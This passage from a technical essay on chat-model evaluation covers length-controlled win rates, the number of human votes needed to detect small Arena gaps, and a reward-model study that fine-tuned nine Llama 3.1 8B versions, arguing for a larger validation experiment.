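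Length control also excludes some of the improvement such a method might make. If people preferred the new answers only because they were shorter, a score that treats all answers as equally long shouldn't rise. The score is better suited to checking whether the answers improved in other ways.

More recent work has the same difficulty. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 14B on conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction. After one round on about 4,000 examples, the plain AlpacaEval win rate rose 12.1 points to 48.8%, but the length-controlled rate rose only 1.8 points to 45.4%. Iterative DPO, a competing method, reached a plain rate of 48.3% and a length-controlled rate of 47.3% after two rounds, so DRIFT was slightly ahead on the first measure and behind on the second. DRIFT also led on WildBench's task score, by 58.4 to 56.6.

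### A validation that would fit

To show that a benchmark can rank fine-tuned versions of one base model, a developer needs several such versions and human votes on them. Some versions should differ mainly in style or length, and others in ability. Otherwise, a benchmark could do well by detecting only one kind of difference.

People should vote on the benchmark's own prompts and answers. If they disagree with the judge about the same answers, the choice of prompts can't be the reason. A second set of votes, on visitors' prompts, would show whether the ranking holds in ordinary use.

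The number of votes depends on the size of the gap. Suppose one version truly wins 52% of decisive votes against another, which corresponds to 14 Arena points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of votes needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}\right)^2}{(0.52 - 0.50)^2} \approx 4{,}900$$

The requirement falls quickly as the gap grows:

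| True win rate | Arena gap | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 |
| 53% | 21 points | 2,200 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 |
| 60% | 70 points | 190 |

If 30% of votes were ties, detecting a 52% win rate would require about 7,000 votes. The calculation also assumes that votes are independent. Six people voting on each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would supply nearly 4,900 votes, but they would be weaker evidence about other prompts than votes on 4,900 different prompts.

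Comparing two models directly takes far fewer votes than ranking them on the public leaderboard. In October 2025, Arena gave an interval of ±7 points for a model with 9,408 votes. If two models each had that many votes, there would be slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference between them, and this would take almost four times as many votes as a direct comparison.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge. If it gives one win-or-lose verdict per prompt in a direct comparison, 805 prompts are enough to detect a win rate of about 55%, and Arena-Hard's 500 are enough for about 56%. A judge that is more decisive than people could detect smaller improvements, as long as it favours the same answers as they do.

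### Nine fine-tuned models on Arena

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used much of this design for a different purpose in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They wanted to know which tests of a reward model predict the quality of a language model trained with it. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the answers. They then used each set of scores to train a separate version of Llama with DPO, keeping the training otherwise identical.

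They put the nine versions on Arena with three unaltered Llama models and collected 12,190 votes in six days, or about 190 per pair. The nine versions scored between 1,172 and 1,216, with intervals of about ±9 points, and the original model scored 1,178. Four were clearly better than the original, and the other five were not clearly better or worse.

After allowing for noise in the votes, the nine scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, close to the 15 points assumed for the narrow set in the earlier worked examples. The reliability of the Arena scores was fairly high, at about 0.93. An analysis of 190 direct votes alone can detect only win rates of 60% or more, but the Bradley-Terry fit also uses results against common opponents, so the experiment could reliably detect gaps of about 19 points.

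Frick and colleagues also measured how well each reward model ranked 20 chat models, using the usual Spearman and Kendall correlations with human votes. These correlations were almost unrelated to the Arena scores of the fine-tuned models. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers predicted those scores better. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score peaked at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst. With nine fine-tuned models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.29 to 0.96.

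This is a warning against relying on pooled correlations, but it isn't a direct test of chat benchmarks. Teaching a model through preferences is a different task from ranking finished models, and the study doesn't report AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard scores for the nine versions. Running both benchmarks on them would be a direct test, although nine versions are too few for a precise answer.

A larger experiment appears feasible. About 27 models are needed to distinguish the invented benchmarks A and B among models of similar strength. With 2,000 votes per model, as in Frick and colleagues' study, the experiment would need about 27,000 votes, because each vote counts for two models. Collecting them at that study's rate would take about two weeks.

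Such a test is still needed with newer judging software. In 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues used a language-model judge to estimate Arena scores for 20 models. Their default judge was off by an average of 54 points, more than the 44-point range of the nine fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Errors might partly cancel between versions of one model if the judge overrates or underrates all of them by a similar amount, but they didn't test this. They did check that most of their benchmarks gave higher scores to larger models in the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, but that again tests sensitivity to general strength.
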